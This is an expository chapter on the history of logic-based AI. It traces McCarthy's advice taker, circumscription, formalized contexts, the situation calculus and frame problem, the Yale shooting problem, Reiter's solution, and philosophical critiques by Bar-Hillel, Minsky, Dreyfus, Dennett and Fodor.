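McCarthy set out to write the axioms that Dreyfus and Collins thought nobody could supply. In December 1958, at a conference in Teddington, England, he described the advice taker, a program that people would improve just by telling it things. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) said a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what people tell it and what it already knows. His single worked example, a trip to the airport, already contains most of the later difficulties of logical AI.

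### From the desk to the airport

A man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. His car is at home too, so he should walk to the car and drive. McCarthy gave the program these facts:

- **Places:** at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county).
- **Ways of travelling:** walkable(home), drivable(county).
- **The goal:** want(at(I, airport)).

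He added that "at" is transitive: if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Three rules cover actions. In the symbols used for the sterile can, with p for a region and a and b for places in it, they are:

- (walkable(p) ∧ at(a, p) ∧ at(b, p) ∧ at(I, a)) → can(go(a, b, walking)): within a walkable region, I can walk from where I am to anywhere else.
- (drivable(p) ∧ at(a, p) ∧ at(b, p) ∧ at(car, a) ∧ at(I, car)) → can(go(a, b, driving)): within a drivable region, I can drive from where the car is to anywhere else, if I am at the car.
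- did(go(a, b, m)) → at(I, b): once I have gone from a to b by some means m, I am at b.

The remaining premises are about plans in general. If an action is possible in one situation and results in another, it leads from the first to the second, and two such actions can form a chain. Under the last premise, if a plan leads from my present situation to something I want, I should do its first step.

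McCarthy listed eight deductions, which amount to this:

1. The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable. So if I am at the desk, I can walk to the car.
2. Home and the airport are both in the county, the county is drivable, and the car is at home. So if I am at the car, I can drive to the airport.
3. Walking therefore leads from the desk to the car, and driving leads from the car to the airport.
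4. Walking and then driving leads from the desk to the airport.
5. I am at the desk and want to be at the airport. So: do(go(desk, car, walking)).

On deriving a sentence that begins with "do", the program carries out the action.

McCarthy required the premises to be general. A machine that could find its way around as well as a person should already have all these premises in memory, except for the goal and the man's present position. Otherwise the programmer would have anticipated the problem, and the machine would deserve no credit for common sense.

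The program would store far more facts than these premises, and deducing consequences from all of them would take too long. McCarthy therefore proposed that the program's intelligence would lie in its procedures for choosing premises. He imagined filing facts under goals. The program would look under "wanting to be at the airport", find nothing, and try the more general heading "wanting to be somewhere", where it would find the rules for walking and driving. Under "wanting something" it would find the rules about plans. He had not worked out the standing orders that would direct this search.

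### Bar-Hillel's objections

The logician and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the conference that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". His first objection in *Discussion of the Paper* was that "at" is not transitive if it means being part of something or right next to it, because a long enough chain of neighbours would put everything next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he was not trying to formalise the English word, and had used "at" as a label for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. This meaning fits the desk, the home and the county, though not quite the man at his desk. The objection does not affect the plan, because none of the eight deductions uses transitivity. It would matter more in a shared database, where another programmer might well read "at" as English.

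Bar-Hillel also complained about what the premises left out. A taxi might be cheaper, the man could cancel his flight, and the right decision depends on the time, the distance and the speed of the car. McCarthy answered that he had simplified on purpose. The program concludes only that the man should walk to his car, not that he will reach the airport, and "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed". This reply doesn't deal with the taxi. Under the last premise, the machine should start any plan that leads to the goal, so if it also had facts about taxis, it would conclude that it should both phone for one and walk to the car. McCarthy could have added a way of comparing plans, but the example contains none.

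Bar-Hillel's main objection concerned relevance. Even if a machine somehow stored "countless millions of facts", it would still have to pick out the few it needed. He did not believe that any program could take an arbitrary problem and divide all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones.

In his reply, McCarthy explained why he wanted to store general rules in memory instead of facts about particular trips. If the county has a hundred places, for example, there are 9,900 possible trips between them, and nobody has memorised them all. That is a good reason to store rules, but it does not explain how the machine finds the right ones. McCarthy also predicted that solving the conceptual problems of the small example would make it easy to add complexity, while Bar-Hillel expected the complexity to grow by many orders of magnitude.

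Bar-Hillel was closer to the truth on this. Thirty years later, McCarthy still thought that expressing the search for a solution in the same language as the facts was a distant goal. But Bar-Hillel's standard was too high. People do not sort all the facts in the universe either, and he remarked that they often fail to find the relevant premises.

McCarthy largely postponed the relevance problem. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes called a formal language epistemologically adequate if it can express the information that a person or machine can actually get. The child's partial knowledge of shop clerks is one test. A traveller planning a flight with a stopover is another. She can't yet know the departure gate for her second flight, but she knows she will be able to find it out when she lands, and the language has to express this without a gate number. Heuristic adequacy is the separate matter of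 finding the solution efficiently. Akman (1995), reviewing McCarthy's collected papers in *V. Lifschitz, ed., Formalizing Common Sense*, found only one of the seventeen that dealt with heuristic adequacy.

Dividing the work this way was reasonable, because no search can find a fact that the language cannot express. As a result, though, much of McCarthy's work bears on whether common sense can be stated in logic, and less of it on whether a machine could reason with a large store of sentences.

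### Why a new fact cannot remove a conclusion

Suppose the man learns that his car battery is flat. Given this new fact, the advice taker would still conclude that he should walk to the car to drive to the airport, because its proof uses only the old premises, and they are all still there.

If a sentence p follows from a set of sentences A, then p also follows from any set B that contains everything in A. Logicians call this property monotonicity. A proof of p from A is a list of steps that start from sentences in A. Those sentences are also in B, so the same list is a proof of p from B. This argument does not depend on the details of first-order logic.

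In everyday reasoning, by contrast, a new fact can change your conclusion even when it is consistent with the earlier facts. McCarthy's 1983 lecture *Common Sense Reasoning* gives the example of asking for a lift. You know that I have a car, so you decide to ask me for a ride. You hear that the car is being repaired, and drop the idea. Then you hear that it will be ready in half an hour, and decide to ask after all.

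Minsky had used this difference as an argument against logic in his 1974 paper on frames. In a logical system, he wrote, each new axiom adds theorems and "none can disappear". Suppose a machine is told not to cross the road if a car is coming. It cannot wait for a proof that no car is coming, because there usually isn't one. If it is also given facts about blind driveways and racing cars, it may never cross. Adding axioms about relevance would not help, since the system would still derive all the useless theorems, along with "annoying statements about their irrelevancy". He raised Bar-Hillel's problem again with the word "near". People apply transitivity to it a few times and then stop, but in a pure logical system one axiom cannot limit the use of another.

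Minsky concluded that the whole approach of separating facts from general rules of inference was at fault, and that a better formalism of the same kind would not fix the problem. He was right that deduction alone cannot produce the reasoning about the lift. But logic may still be useful for common sense if a reasoner can combine it with other methods. Minsky himself described another way to decide whether to cross the road, available in the programming language PLANNER: try for a limited time to prove that a car *is* coming, and cross if the attempt fails. A reasoner following this rule draws a conclusion from the lack of a proof. McCarthy wanted to make such rules as precise as deduction.

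### How circumscription works

In his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Minsky challenged supporters of logic to express what everyone knows about birds and flying. Birds can fly unless they are ostriches, or dead, or subject to any other exception someone might think of.

In the draft *A Bird Can Fly*, McCarthy (1982) explained why a longer axiom would not be enough. If the axiom excludes ostriches, critics will raise other exceptions, including some that can't be part of everyone's common sense because nobody has heard of them before. The axiom could instead state that a bird can fly unless something prevents it. But with deduction alone, this means only that a bird can fly unless it can't. The machine also has to assume that nothing prevents the bird from flying unless the facts indicate otherwise.

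Circumscription, which McCarthy had introduced in 1980, supplies this assumption. McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, expressed many kinds of default with a single predicate, ab, for "abnormal". Here is a shortened version of his bird axioms, with the aspects renumbered:

- ∀x ((bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect1(x))) → flies(x)): a bird flies unless it is abnormal in aspect 1.
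- ∀x (penguin(x) → ab(aspect1(x))): penguins are abnormal in aspect 1.
- ∀x ((penguin(x) ∧ ¬ab(aspect2(x))) → ¬flies(x)): a penguin does not fly unless it is abnormal in aspect 2.
- ∀x (penguin(x) → bird(x)): penguins are birds.

The sign ¬ means "not". Each abnormality applies to only one aspect of a bird, so a machine can still assume that a bird that cannot fly has feathers.

Let A(ab, flies, penguin) stand for all the known facts, joined by "and". Circumscribing ab replaces A with a stronger sentence:

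A(ab, flies, penguin) ∧ ∀ab′ ∀flies′ ∀penguin′ [(A(ab′, flies′, penguin′) ∧ ∀z (ab′(z) → ab(z))) → ∀z (ab(z) → ab′(z))]

The part before the square bracket repeats the facts. The part inside it compares the set of things that are actually abnormal with every other set that could be. The machine may also change which things fly and which are penguins, as long as the facts remain true, but not which things are birds. If another set makes the facts true and includes only things that were already abnormal, it must include all of them, so nobody could remove an abnormality without contradicting the facts.

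Now tell the machine that Tweety is a bird. These are the main possibilities, assuming that the two aspects are distinct:

| Is Tweety a penguin? | Abnormal in aspect 1? | Abnormal in aspect 2? | Does Tweety fly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes or no |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | yes | yes or no |

Only the top row has no abnormality, so circumscription selects it, and the machine concludes that Tweety flies. If we then add the sentence penguin(Tweety), the two rows where Tweety is not a penguin contradict the facts. Of the remaining rows, circumscription selects the one with one abnormality over the one with two. The machine now concludes that Tweety does not fly, dropping its earlier conclusion even though no sentence was deleted.

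This is possible even though the deduction is still monotonic. The circumscribed sentence is built from all the known facts, so a new fact produces a new circumscribed sentence instead of being added to the old one. Akman reports that McCarthy described circumscription as an enlargement of first-order logic, not a separate nonmonotonic logic. The enlargement is considerable, since "for all" now ranges over predicates as well as things.

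The bottom row of the table allows for exceptions to exceptions. McCarthy suggested that an ostrich might fly if gravity were low enough and the air dense enough. Builders can add such a case later without changing the existing axioms.

However, circumscription requires someone to decide which predicates the machine may change. In McCarthy's full version, objects generally cannot fly, so every bird is an exception. If the machine may also change what counts as a bird, and has no facts about any particular bird, it can avoid all abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. McCarthy proposed to store these decisions in a separate "policy" database, which he called "somewhat unsatisfactory". Minsky had argued that every fact needs further facts about how to use it, and the need for a policy database partly supports his argument.

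Defaults can also conflict. Suppose people normally live in the same city as their spouse and in the same city as their employer. Pat's wife lives in Vancouver and Pat's employer is in Toronto. Circumscription lets us conclude only that Pat lives in one city or the other. It doesn't provide a way to weigh the evidence for each, and McCarthy recommended it for cases where a snap decision is good enough.

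Circumscription therefore answers the claim that logical methods can never withdraw a conclusion. It does much less to show whether a machine could use the method on a large database, which would contain thousands of defaults.

### Normal circumstances

In section 27 of *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein considered whether there could be a rule for when a mistake in a calculation is impossible. He thought such a rule would have to contain the words "in normal circumstances". He added that we recognise normal circumstances but "cannot precisely describe them", and can at most describe "a range of abnormal ones".

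McCarthy's axioms have the same structure. They describe no normal bird, only some abnormal ones such as penguins, and circumscription counts everything else as normal. McCarthy turned what Wittgenstein's remark describes into a method, apparently without having the remark in mind, and did not refute it. He showed that a formal system can use the idea of normal circumstances without defining them. The remark is therefore poor support for the claim that nobody can formalise common sense, although Wittgenstein did not use it for that purpose.

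The word "recognise" is harder to accommodate. A program that presumes Tweety is normal has only failed to find evidence of an abnormality, which is not recognising anything. A person who learns that Tweety's feet are set in concrete sees at once that Tweety can't fly, even without ever having heard of such a case. Given the same fact, a program that has only a list of flightless species will conclude that Tweety flies.

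McCarthy used this example himself. He wrote that a builder might list ostriches as an exception in advance, but that a machine would have to work out the case of the bird in concrete from what it knows about concrete and about how birds fly. A program that can derive exceptions that nobody listed from such general facts can do a good part of what Wittgenstein called recognising, but if builders have to add each exception after the program makes a mistake, it has only their list. The bird axioms do not show whether general facts can generate unlisted exceptions, because they include nothing about concrete or the mechanics of flight.

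McCarthy also noticed that "normal" need not mean "usual". In the example of the man who orders a bird cage, if the builder leaves off the top, a judge will let the customer refuse to pay, even though he never mentioned that his bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains that the top wasted money, the judge will side with the builder. The convention that a bird can fly unless the customer says otherwise would work even if most caged birds could not fly. It determines what people may leave unsaid, and it depends on the practice of ordering cages as much as on the biology of birds.

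### "He's in the car"

People leave much unsaid when they speak. Someone looking out of a window says "He's in the car" to a friend who can't see the street. The sentence does not specify who he is, which car he is in, or when. This is a serious problem for a database that any program could use at any time. In the draft *Notes on Formalized Contexts*, McCarthy (1986) held that such a database requires a formal notion of context, because no context is completely general.

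His solution was to treat contexts as objects that the machine can name and reason about. The formula holds(p, c) means that the statement p is true in the context c. He wrote the remark at the window as:

holds(at(he, inside(car)), c17)

The context c17 supplies the man, the car and the time. McCarthy then imagined a more general context, c5, which he associated with Stanford's computer science department in the 1980s. People there know what cars are and who certain names refer to, but have no particular man or car in mind. In c5 the statement has to be more explicit, roughly "Timothy McCarthy is inside the car that belongs to John McCarthy". An even more general context might not make clear which John McCarthy is meant.

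The machine needs rules for moving between contexts. One of McCarthy's rules carries statements from a narrower context to a more general one, where c1 ≤ c2 means that c2 is the more general:

∀c1 ∀c2 ∀p ((c1 ≤ c2 ∧ holds(p, c1) ∧ ¬ab1(p, c1, c2)) → holds(p, c2))

So whatever is true in the narrower context is true in the more general one, unless something about the move is abnormal. A companion rule works in the other direction, and both are defaults, like the rule that birds fly. "People fit into cars" should pass from c17 to c5 unchanged, but "He's in the car" should not, because c5 doesn't specify who "he" is. Builders would have to mark that move as abnormal and add another sentence that translates "he" into "Timothy McCarthy". McCarthy and Buvač call sentences that connect contexts in this way lifting formulas in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)* (1997).

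Contexts also give a better answer to Bar-Hillel's complaint about "at". *Steps toward Formalizing Context* (Akman and Surav, 1996) quotes McCarthy imagining an adversary who haggles over "on" in "The book is on the table" by inventing difficulties about what can lie between the book and the table. An axiom that anticipated every such difficulty would be too long for everyday use. With contexts, builders can keep a short axiom for ordinary tables and add a different one where a difficulty really arises.

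McCarthy did not think this process would ever reach a context with nothing left unsaid. He wrote that every context "involves unstated presuppositions, both linguistic and factual", and that there is no maximally general context. Even the general database of common sense would have its own context, which he called C0. He called contexts "rich", meaning that nobody can describe them fully. A person or machine can still know facts about a context without knowing all its assumptions.

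His example of a hidden assumption came from Boyle's law, which relates the volume of a gas to its pressure. Suppose C0 includes the law, and someone discovers that temperature matters too. The machine would have to step outside C0, state the assumption that the temperature is constant, and look for a more general law. By 1993, in *Notes on Formalizing Context*, McCarthy thought that making this fully possible would probably require extensions of logic beyond nonmonotonic reasoning.

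### Did McCarthy concede the philosophers' point?

Penco's comparison of contexts with language games rests partly on this denial of a universal context. Penco describes a traveller who needs only a timetable and a ticket to catch a flight. If she loses the ticket, she needs a more detailed description of the situation, and if the airline cancels the flight, she needs a different description. No single description is complete for every purpose. Wittgenstein likewise wrote that what a complete description includes depends on its purpose.

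This similarity is real, but Penco overstates it when he describes McCarthy's picture of language as an unordered mixture of contexts. McCarthy ordered at least some contexts by generality, and his rules for moving statements between contexts depend on that order, though he denied that there is a most general context. Wittgenstein did not arrange language games by generality. A language game also includes activities, while holds(p, c) means only that statement p is true in context c. Dreyfus could accept every formula about contexts and still object that the activities are missing.

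Even so, McCarthy's claim about presuppositions sounds like something his critics might have written. Whether it gives them what they need depends on which of two claims they are making:

- For every context, there is some presupposition that it leaves unstated.
- There is some presupposition that every context leaves unstated.

McCarthy asserted only that every context leaves something unstated. It doesn't follow that any one thing is left unstated in every context, just as every whole number has a larger one although no whole number is larger than all the others. A machine could state the presuppositions of C0 in a more general context, and those of that context in another, so that each presupposition is stated somewhere. The doubt that common sense can all be stated holds only if some presupposition can't be stated in any context. Dreyfus and Searle went further and denied that the background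 consists of presuppositions at all, which McCarthy did not concede.

McCarthy conceded that nobody can make everything explicit at once. This agrees with Polanyi's objection to complete control by explicit rules, and with the experience of Husserl, who always found more to state. It also makes the doubt about inference harder to answer, because a machine that relies on unstated assumptions has to detect when one of them fails. If a gas expands on a hot day while the pressure stays the same, the machine needs to identify the temperature as the likely cause, rather than, say, a faulty gauge. McCarthy called for tools to do this in his 1989 paper but did not provide them.

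## Can logic say what an action leaves unchanged and what might go wrong?

The man who walks from his desk to his car can drive to the airport only if the car is still there. McCarthy's premises for the advice taker put the car at home but gave no time, so the program could not work out whether the car might have gone. A machine that plans several steps ahead must work out what will be true after each step. Mostly this means working out what has stayed the same, which turned out to be surprisingly hard to express in logic.

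### Situations and their results

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the situation calculus, a way of writing about change in first-order logic. A situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the machine only ever has some facts about it. A fluent is anything that can differ from one situation to another, such as whether it is raining in a given place. The term result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that follows when person p does action a in situation s. One of their axioms is about opening a safe, f, with a key, k:

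(has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, f) ∧ at(p, f, s)) → open(f, result(p, opens(f, k), s))

In words, if p is at the safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open after p opens it with that key.

McCarthy and Hayes ran into trouble when they tried to prove that a man who looks up a friend's number in the directory and dials it will talk to the friend. Their premises included that the friend was at home and that the man had a telephone. The conclusion still did not follow, because the friend might have left home, or the man might have lost his telephone, while he was reading the directory. They added a clause under which looking up a number changes neither of these things, and admitted that this was "quite ad hoc".

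A system with 100 actions and 200 fluents might need 100 × 200 = 20,000 such clauses, each stating that a particular action leaves a particular fluent unchanged. Soutchanski's *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025) puts the worst case at 40,000, because it counts separate sentences for fluents that stay true and fluents that stay false. Nearly all of them would be as dull as "painting a chair does not move it". McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

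Ordinary computer programs don't have this problem. When a program changes the stored location of a chair, the stored colour stays the same because nothing has overwritten it. But a logical sentence about the chair's location implies nothing about its colour. McCarthy and Hayes considered borrowing the programmer's method, so that a description of an action would list only what changes. They also sketched a more logical solution, in which the machine could conclude that something was "probably" true if it was normally true and consistent with everything else. They warned that these ideas were very tentative.

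### The law of inertia

By the 1980s McCarthy could use circumscription to state a single default for every fact and every event. Slightly simplified, his commonsense law of inertia is:

∀p ∀e ∀s ((holds(p, s) ∧ ¬ab(p, e, s)) → holds(p, result(e, s)))

If p is true in situation s, it is still true after event e, unless e is abnormal for p in s. The abstract *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) gives the same law in English: "Generally, things remain as they were." Builders would then write axioms only for changes, and circumscription would rule out all other abnormalities. If this had worked, the law would have replaced the 20,000 sentences with one.

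### The gun that unloads itself

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, two computer scientists at Yale University, tested the idea on a very small example. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, combined the law of inertia with three axioms:

- holds(alive, S0): a certain person is alive at the start.
- ∀s holds(loaded, result(load, s)): after someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
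- ∀s (holds(loaded, s) → (ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s)))): shooting the person with a loaded gun is abnormal for staying alive, and leaves the person dead.

Someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots. Call the situations after these events S1, S2 and S3. Everyone expects the person to be dead in S3, but circumscription allows two outcomes:

| | Gun after waiting (S2) | Person after the shot (S3) | The only abnormality |
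|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | loaded | dead | the shot ends the person's life |
| Unexpected outcome | not loaded | alive | the gun stops being loaded during the wait |

In the second outcome the gun unloads itself while nobody touches it. This breaks no axiom, because the law of inertia allows exceptions.

Every outcome has an abnormality. The gun is loaded in S1. If it is still loaded in S2, the shot is abnormal by the third axiom. If it isn't, the wait is abnormal by the law of inertia. Circumscription prefers one outcome to another only if it lacks some of the other's abnormalities and adds none. Here each outcome has one abnormality that the other lacks, so neither is preferred, and counting abnormalities doesn't break the tie. The machine can conclude only what is true in both outcomes, so it can't determine whether the person is alive or dead after the shot.

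Hanks and McDermott traced the unexpected outcome to reasoning backwards. Suppose the machine starts with the shot and assumes that the person comes through it unchanged. Then the gun must have become unloaded during the wait. People start with the loading and work forwards. To copy them, a logic would have to prefer outcomes in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham had proposed such a logic, and Vladimir Lifschitz had extended circumscription so that builders could specify the order. Hanks and McDermott noted that even this preference isn't always right, because after several years of waiting it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded.

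They showed that two rival nonmonotonic logics, one of them McDermott's own, had the same trouble. They concluded that if builders have to choose a special preference for each kind of problem, the preference is the real theory of the reasoning and the circumscription axiom is only decoration.

McCarthy (1986) had already replied to an earlier version of the paper in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He was surprised that they were so pessimistic "on the small amount of evidence you have", and suspected that different axioms, perhaps ones that treated causes as objects, would solve the problem. He argued that a definite negative result would need to identify some general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack, as had happened once before with monotonicity. He also denied that circumscription should always pick a single outcome, because the available facts leave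 some questions unanswered. That is a good defence in the case of Pat, whose wife and employer are in different cities, but not in the case of the man who is shot, because people have no doubt about what happens to him. In his 1989 paper McCarthy still described the solutions as "not yet entirely satisfactory".

McCarthy was right that one example could not discredit logic in general. But the example did show that a single rule, "assume as little abnormality as possible", is not enough for reasoning about change. It supports the doubt about whether logic can draw the right conclusions from common-sense facts. It does not affect the doubt about whether those facts can be stated in logic, because all the relevant facts in the example are easy to write down.

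### Listing everything that can change a fact

Raymond Reiter, a logician at the University of Toronto, published the best-known repair in 1991. The reading list in the University at Buffalo's *The Situation Calculus* gives his title, which promised "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". Instead of minimising abnormality, Reiter wrote one sentence for each fluent that covers everything that can make it true or false. These sentences are called successor-state axioms. For the gun and the person, leaving out who does the action, they could be:

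- ∀a ∀s (holds(loaded, result(a, s)) ↔ (a = load ∨ (holds(loaded, s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)))
- ∀a ∀s (holds(alive, result(a, s)) ↔ (holds(alive, s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ holds(loaded, s))))

The sign ∨ means "or". Under the first axiom, the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was loaded before and the action was not shooting. Under the second, the person is alive after an action if and only if he was alive before and the action was not a shot from a loaded gun.

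Now the Yale story has only one outcome. Loading makes the gun loaded in S1. Waiting is not shooting, so the gun is still loaded in S2. The next action is a shot from a loaded gun, so the person is not alive in S3. This is plain first-order deduction. Neither axiom mentions waiting or the other 97 actions the machine might know about, but "for every a" covers them all.

Soutchanski counts one such axiom for each fluent and one for each action, stating when the action is possible. With 200 fluents and 100 actions, that gives 300 sentences instead of 40,000. His total leaves out the axioms that distinguish one action from another, such as waiting from shooting in the proof. With 100 actions, there are 4,950 pairs to distinguish, though a general convention about names can cover them.

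The axioms depend on the builder having listed every cause of a change, which Soutchanski calls the causal completeness assumption. An earlier idea, explanation closure, rests on the same assumption. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* gives the example of a robot that was holding an object and no longer is. If the robot can let go of things only by putting them down, it must have put the object down. If a friend can also secretly take the bullets out of the gun, the first axiom above is false, and someone has to rewrite it. This is a problem for an advice taker, which should need only the new fact about the friend. *Explanation Closure* replies that the ordinary axioms about effects are no safer. "Someone with paint and a brush can paint the wall" fails if the paint has dried out or the brush is the wrong size, and researchers rely on such axioms anyway. The reply is fair, but it defends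 Reiter's method by showing that other methods have a similar weakness.

Reiter's "sometimes" covers further restrictions on the method. According to Soutchanski, the basic version applies to simple actions with definite results, performed one after another, whose indirect effects the builder has worked out in advance. Brachman and Levesque (2005) add that this version of the calculus can't represent how long an action takes, two actions at once, or events that nobody has named. Researchers have extended it in several of these directions. Soutchanski's July 2025 tutorial also covers time, continuous change, and planning when nobody has named all the objects in advance.

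Other solutions keep the defaults. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that Reiter had proposed one in 1980, a rule that a fact true now stays true if it is consistent to assume so. The Yale paper had not tested this rule, and researchers neglected it for years. In 1987 they noticed that Prolog already used similar rules. In Lifschitz's example, Alice is in a room when Bob enters, and a six-line Prolog program correctly answers that both are now in the room, although no line states that Bob's arrival leaves Alice where she was. A program with such rules can infer "the shot kills" from "the gun is loaded", but it can't infer "the gun was not loaded" from "the person survived", which the Yale problem required.

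Murray Shanahan used the event calculus, a related language that records which events happen at which times and which facts each event starts or ends. In his 1997 solution, the machine first assumes that the only events and effects are those the facts require, and then applies the law of inertia. Since nothing in the story makes waiting unload a gun, it concludes that the gun stays loaded. IBM (2005) has a version of the Yale case for event-calculus software, filed under Shanahan's name.

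The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". Shanahan wrote the entry, so he was partly judging his own work, but others agree. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, says time is the only commonsense domain where representation is close to solved. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, points out that successor-state axioms make it easy to *state* what stays the same, but a machine that needs a full picture still has to *infer* it, fact by fact. With 200 fluents and a plan of ten steps, that is 2,000 inferences. A machine answering a single question can avoid most of this by working backwards from the question. To find out whether the person is alive, it needs to trace only the person and the gun.

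### The rowing boat

The axiom about the safe also assumes that the lock has not rusted. In 1980 McCarthy used a rowing boat to illustrate this difficulty, which is called the qualification problem. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size for each other. You could add conditions until the rule was almost impossible to use, and someone would still think of another.

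McCarthy and Hayes had run into this problem in 1969 with their example of a telephone call. Someone might have torn the page out of the phone book or inked over the number, the caller may be blind, or the friend might suddenly fall ill. Davis gives a more recent example of a robot waiter fetching a drink. The robot should not use a glass that is broken or dirty, or that has soap or a cockroach in it.

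Successor-state axioms do not help with this. Soutchanski acknowledges that the approach ignores "minor" qualifications and assumes that the builder has stated all the conditions for each action. Circumscription does better because the builder does not have to list the possible obstacles. The builder can write that a person can row across unless something is abnormal, just as a bird can fly unless something is abnormal.

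The machine still needs general facts to recognise an obstacle that nobody listed, as it did with the bird whose feet were in concrete. If someone mentions a hole in the boat, the machine will still recommend rowing unless its database contains the facts that water enters through holes and that boats full of water sink. How well the "unless" clause works therefore depends on how many other facts the machine has, so the qualification problem is mostly a problem of supplying enough of them.

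McCarthy and Hayes objected to replacing the clause with a probability, such as a 98 per cent chance of getting across, because people seldom have the information to supply such numbers. Most of us expect a rowing boat to work but have no figure in mind for the chance that it will.

### When to stop thinking

In 1978 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the frame problem a wider meaning. He asked how a creature with many beliefs can update them when it acts, so that they stay "roughly faithful to the world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Jerry Fodor asked much the same about a robot in 1983. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, for example, it has to change its record of where the cup is, and of where the spoon is if there was one in the cup. It can leave its records of the room's temperature and the teapot's position alone. A robot that knew as much as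 a person could hardly go through everything it knew each time it moved its arm.

Most programs use what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They update the facts that an action is known to affect and leave the rest alone. Fodor asked how a robot could know that it had updated enough facts. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

The robot could consider only the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on what it is doing. After it moves a cup, it needs to know that it can now fill the cup if it is making tea, or that a patch of shelf is now empty if it is cleaning the cupboard. A builder could write rules for which facts are relevant in each context, but Dreyfus objected that the robot would then have to recognise the context from features that are relevant only in some wider context, which it would also have to recognise, and so on. Fodor added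 that nobody can fix in advance which facts are relevant, because anything a person knows might turn out to bear on anything else, as happens in science.

Dennett thought AI had discovered a deep problem about knowledge that generations of philosophers had missed. He was a little unfair to Bar-Hillel, who had raised it with McCarthy in 1958.

Fodor also objected to the law of inertia itself. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes an astronomical number of particles from fridgeons into non-fridgeons, so it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged. A builder can easily handle this in logic by storing one changeable fact, that the fridge is on, and defining fridgeons in terms of it. But logic doesn't explain why "fridgeon" is a bad predicate and "red" a good one. McCarthy could leave that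 choice to the builders, as he did with other predicates.

Fodor also wanted to know what justifies the law of inertia. Another philosopher, John Pollock, argued in *Defeasible Reasoning* that a presumption of stability, which new evidence can overturn, has to be a basic part of how we reason about the world. This puts the law close to what Wittgenstein called a hinge. Pollock still thought it could be treated formally. In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, he proposed rules to handle both the frame problem and the qualification problem, using the system of reasoning in OSCAR, his design for an artificial agent.

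### What the logicians left open

Reiter, Shanahan and others showed how to state briefly what a known action leaves unchanged. Fodor and Dreyfus asked how a machine with a vast store of facts finds the few that matter now. Solving the first problem can help with the second. The successor-state axiom for "alive" mentions only shooting and the state of the gun, so the machine can ignore the weather. But the builder decided what was relevant, and the machine only looks it up. If the builder forgot about bulletproof vests, the machine will not take them into account.

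One of the logicians' replies is that people also overlook things. Beginners at chess, for example, miss consequences they have all the information to foresee. A machine with limited time can therefore stop reasoning early and still be as sensible as we are. This is enough to reject the demand that a machine get everything right. But as Fodor said, it doesn't explain where to stop, and a machine that stops in the wrong place will be much stupider than a person.

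A second reply is that a machine doesn't need to examine every fact in order to draw on any of them. A search engine can find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion without reading them all when you search. This is a good answer to the objection that an open-ended store of facts must be too slow to use. But the robot has to work out for itself that mandolins matter to its problem with bananas, whereas the search engine is given both words by its user.

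The third reply is to avoid the question. Someone who wants useful programs, and makes no claims about human thought, can choose tasks in which the relevant facts are known in advance. That is reasonable engineering, but McCarthy could not give this reply, because nobody can know in advance which facts a level-four program will need.

So the wider problem supports the doubt about inference, but it doesn't show that logic is the wrong medium, because other approaches face it too. Dreyfus himself thought that Rodney Brooks's robots, which worked without logical descriptions of the world, only "finesse" the problem, since they respond to a few fixed features of their surroundings. The problem must also be solvable, because people manage well enough. The regress of contexts must end in some process that picks out what matters without first describing the context, just as the regress of rules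 ends in a mechanism. The logicians had not said what that process was. Their test cases gave them little reason to, because a story with three actions and a gun has so few facts that a program can check them all.

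## How much common sense has been written down in logic?

A story with three actions and a gun is weak evidence on whether anyone could write down common sense as a whole. In 1978 Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author on the situation calculus, proposed a much larger trial. His "Naive Physics Manifesto" called for a formal theory of everything ordinary people know about the physical world. Several researchers have since tried to write down parts of common sense, and their results are the best evidence on the doubt about scale.

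### Hayes and the physics of liquids

Davis (1998), in *The Naive Physics Perplex*, lists Hayes's four requirements. The theory should cover the whole range of everyday physical events, describe them in reasonable detail, and use one formal framework throughout. It should also be dense, with many facts for each concept, because a symbol in logic means only what the axioms make it mean. If the only axiom about "water" is that water is a liquid, the symbol could also stand for petrol.

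Hayes planned to divide the work into clusters of closely connected concepts, such as support, measuring scales, "inside and outside", and liquids. Each member of a committee would formalise one cluster, and the committee would meet to fit the results together. Hayes wrote that in a well-chosen cluster "assertions suggest themselves faster than one can write them down". Davis, who spent decades on such work, admitted that this had never happened to him. He found formalisation slow and delicate, because he had to guard against inconsistencies and gaps at every step.

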